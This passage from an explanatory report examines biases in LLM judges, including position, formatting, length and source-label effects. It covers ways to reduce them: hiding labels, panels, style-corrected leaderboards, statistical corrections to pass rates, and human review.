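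Calling more ties lowers accuracy when one answer really is better. Soumik also used 200 comparisons from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Running both orders lowered every judge's accuracy, by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because any verdict that changed with the order became a tie, and a tie was always wrong. The combined strategy cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. Reasoning alone didn't lower any judge's accuracy and raised Claude's from 74% to 87%, so it is the safest of these changes for a developer who can't test them all.

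### Removing the cue

Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but tested neither. The first is more likely to work, because a judge can't favor an answer for its bold text if all the answers are formatted alike, and telling judges to ignore length didn't reliably work in tests by Zheng and colleagues or Lukassen and colleagues.

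Removing formatting can also make an answer harder to read. Claude chose the formatted version of every maths answer but favoured neither version overall in creative writing, and a reader may well find a calculation easier to follow as a list. If presentation matters, the developer can score it separately.

Hiding labels is just as simple and needs no extra model calls. The software can delete the author's name, nationality and earlier marks before it builds the prompt. This doesn't remove bias unrelated to labels, including bias based on dialect, which is part of the text.

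If a claim depends on who the writer is, the evaluator can first judge the argument without the label that identifies the writer, so that identity doesn't affect the verdict. A separate step can then check the claim.

### Fixed criteria

The evidence that a detailed rubric helps a judge score responses on their content is weak. In Soumik's test, the rubric alone changed agreement by between −1.0 and +2.2 points.

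In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues compared a detailed rubric with a prompt that just asked for a score from 1 to 10. They trained one copy of a small model on 50 clean answers and another on 50 answers with added flaws, such as padding or irrelevant references. GPT-4o then scored both copies' answers to new questions. The table shows how much higher the clean copy scored.

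| Test questions | Short prompt | Detailed rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Open-ended questions (JudgeLM) | 0.40 | 1.17 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the rubric made GPT-4o stricter but left the relative penalty for biased answers stable. These figures don't fit that conclusion well, because the gap shrank on one set and grew on the other two. Some of the gap may also reflect differences in quality. The researchers suggest four remedies but tested none of them as a fix: better prompts, a separate check for bias, recalibrating or retraining the judge, and panels with human oversight.

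The order in which the judge works may matter more than the criteria it uses. Proof-Before-Preference, which locks the judge's notes before it can score, nearly eliminated the effect of labels, but mostly by producing ties.

### Asking the question both ways

*DeFrame* is a method for making a model less sensitive to how a question is worded. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
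2. It rewrites the question with the opposite framing. For example, "men are more rational than women" becomes "women are more emotional than men".
3. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly.
4. It revises its first answer to follow the guideline.

The main experiments used eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One benchmark, BBQ, describes two people and asks a question that invites a stereotype, such as which of them did something wrong. The researchers used the questions that don't give enough information to decide, so the right answer is "unknown". They measured

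framing disparity = bias on positively worded questions − bias on negatively worded questions.

On average, the method reduced this disparity by 92% and the bias score by 93%. Much of the improvement can come from asking the model to revise its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, revision alone cut the disparity on questions about disability from 12.3 points to 2.1, and the full method cut it to 0.2. But on questions about gender, revision alone increased the disparity from 3.9 to 5.1, while the full method reduced it to 2.5.

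These models were answering questions, not grading text, so the result may not carry over to evaluators. A model that always answered "unknown" would also score perfectly on both measures. And the method takes four model calls per question, which is expensive for an evaluator that handles millions of posts.

In a cheaper version, a moderation system could ask the judge separately whether a post is toxic and whether it is non-toxic, then send the post to a person if the answers conflict. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, this would have sent about 2% of posts to a person with GPT-5 as the judge, and 18% with the average judge. This method takes two calls per post and misses any error that both answers share.

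### A stronger judge

Upgrading the judge reduces some biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that the weakest of eight judges, Qwen3 1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, while four MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%. A measure of the preference for padding fell from 0.55 to about 0.13.

A newer or larger model isn't always a better judge. The researchers made 18 comparisons between a model and the next one up in its family. Only two showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests, and both compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one. No judge was best on every dataset. Lukassen and colleagues found no improvement in the newer judges for emotional tone.

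### When panels help

Using several judges works well if their errors are unrelated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For the right answer, Kohli used the majority view of 100 people. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, then

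effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

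On one dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But Kohli needed the answer key to identify the best judge, which a developer may not have. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first dataset, so the panel still beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average.

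Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Letting two judges debate changed the results more, but this may only reflect the weaker judge adopting the stronger one's verdicts. Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 scored 89.7% together, while GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone.

A majority vote doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, even when they vote independently. If five judges each independently choose the formatted one of two equally good answers 70% of the time, a majority will choose it 84% of the time. The panel's signed bias is then +0.67, compared with +0.40 for each judge.

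Panels are more useful when the judges' biases lean in different directions. All five of Soumik's judges favoured formatting, with an average score of +0.53, so mixing them would not remove that bias. On length, two of the five leaned slightly in the opposite direction from the rest, and the average was +0.18, well below Llama's +0.44. A developer should therefore measure each judge's signed bias before choosing a panel, because picking models from different companies isn't enough.

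### Correcting a ranking for style

Developers can also leave the judge as it is and correct its results. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers, ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used to train reward models. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), added style to the formula:

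log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference.

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that A wins. The data from all the votes determine both the strengths and γ, the effect of style. For length, the style difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which the researchers then normalise. The formula has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

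For example, suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 60% of votes, so the log-odds are 0.41. A's answers are three times as long, so the length difference is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. If γ is 0.5 and we skip the normalising step, length explains 0.25 of the 0.41, leaving 0.16. A would therefore win about 54% of votes with equally long answers.

On the real data, length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a second leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

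The correction needs no extra votes or model calls, but it can remove credit for real merit along with the bias. A longer answer may be better because it explains more, and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that their analysis can't separate this effect from bias. In *Play Favorites* (2025), LLM judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the relationship effectively disappeared once the analysis accounted for reference scores, so deducting marks for length would have introduced a bias against long answers.

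A safer approach is to correct only the differences between LLM judges' scores and people's. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) does this with 47 features of the answers, such as word count, sentiment and creativity. The LLM judges gave longer answers lower scores than people did, and gave less credit for creativity. This method needs human ratings of the same answers, and it treats people's preferences as correct.

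### Correcting a pass rate

When an evaluator grades answers as pass or fail, people can check a sample of those answers and use the results to correct the overall pass rate. Suppose a company tests two customer-service systems, one warm and one plain, and both pass 70% of the time. People check a sample from each and find that the evaluator accepts 95% of good answers from both systems. But it rejects only 70% of the warm system's bad answers, compared with 90% of the plain system's.

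Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (pass rate + share of bad answers rejected − 1) / (share of good answers accepted + share of bad answers rejected − 1).

For the warm system, this gives

(0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 62%,

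and for the plain system,

(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.85 ≈ 71%.

Counts per 1,000 answers from each system show why. The warm system wrote about 615 good answers and 385 bad ones. The evaluator passed 585 of the good ones and 115 of the bad ones, for a total of 700. The plain system wrote about 706 good answers and 294 bad ones. The evaluator passed 671 of the good ones and 29 of the bad ones, which is also 700.

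The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The human checkers are right.
- The evaluator's error rates in each sample also hold for the rest of that system's answers.
- The evaluator does better than guessing, so that the bottom of the fraction is above zero.
- The error rates are exact. In practice they are estimates, which makes the result less certain.

Each system needs its own sample. If the company had pooled the two and used an average rejection rate of 80%, the formula would have given both systems 67% and hidden the difference.

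Pooling can even reverse a result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with biology questions from a benchmark that has an answer key. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B according to the answer key. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
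| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, shared sample | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate samples | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse. The problem was the denominator, Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a number that small magnifies errors. In the customer-service example, J is 0.65 for the warm system and 0.85 for the plain one. Fiedler recommends reporting J and its uncertainty for each system, stating whether the systems share a sample, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between systems.

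PPI++, the only method in the table that got the direction right, starts from the human verdicts:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (evaluator's pass rate on the other answers − evaluator's pass rate on the sample).

The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the evaluator is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on human judgments.

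### Is the evaluator still worth using?

If people have to check a sample anyway, the company could ignore the evaluator and use their verdicts directly. Suppose people check 200 random answers from each customer-service system and the evaluator judges another 1,000 from each. The expected margins of error for the nine-point gap, treating all the samples as independent, are:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
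|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | ±9.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | ±9.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.6 points |

The formula does slightly worse than the 400 human verdicts alone, despite 2,000 extra verdicts from the evaluator. Only PPI++ gives a margin clearly smaller than the gap.

Lee and colleagues work out when their correction beats human verdicts alone. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

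Their formula does have one advantage over PPI++, which needs a sample that resembles the rest of the answers. Their formula still works if the sample contains a different share of good answers, as it would if staff had deliberately checked more complaints.

These methods correct only totals. The company learns that about 115 of the warm system's 700 passes were undeserved, but not which ones. For the same reason, the methods don't help a student or job applicant who received a wrong verdict.

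### Advice for users

The University of Zurich's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* (2025) gives four recommendations based on Germani and Spitale's study:

1. Remove information about the author and source from the prompt.
2. Run the same question with and without the source, or compare the answer with a second model's.
3. Ask for scores on fixed criteria, such as evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments, with a brief explanation of each.
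4. Have a person review the result, especially if it affects people.

The first has the strongest support, because a model can't react to a label it doesn't receive. The second can reveal a large effect if the user repeats each version several times. The third could make a verdict easier to dispute, even if it doesn't make the verdict more accurate. How much the fourth helps depends on what the reviewer sees and when.

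### Does human review correct the verdict?

Reviewers usually see one verdict at a time, so they can easily miss a bias that shows only across many cases, such as the differences in essay feedback that Tan and colleagues found. A plausible explanation may also persuade them that a wrong verdict is right.

People also share some of the evaluators' preferences, and a reviewer who prefers warm answers is a poor check on an evaluator that favors them too. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of chatbot answers that people had voted on. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Better answers may also tend to be more positive, so tone may not explain the whole difference. Some preferences about tone are also legitimate, since a user who asks a chatbot to "roast me" wants a harsh reply.

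None of these studies measured how many slanted verdicts reviewers corrected. A good experiment would have one group review the AI's verdicts and another judge the same texts without seeing the verdicts. If the first group's decisions lean the same way as the AI's and the second group's don't, the review isn't working.

Until an organisation has run such a test, its reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the AI's. This takes as long as judging the text without AI, so most organisations will want to do it only for some cases. In Kohli's study, reviewing every item on which the nine judges weren't unanimous would have covered about 90% of the panel's errors, but people would have had to review 68% of the items. The dataset had unusually many ambiguous items, so ordinary work might need less review. Reviewers would still need to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts,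 because 9% of them were wrong.

### Rights to an explanation or a review

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting a loan or job application can qualify. When an organisation relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. They are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

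It is less clear how this applies when a person makes the final decision but nearly always follows the AI. An applicant can still ask what information the evaluator received and which criteria it applied. Those answers are more useful than the evaluator's rationale because they could show that the prompt included a name or an earlier score. It is most useful to request a new assessment by someone who hasn't seen the AI's verdict.
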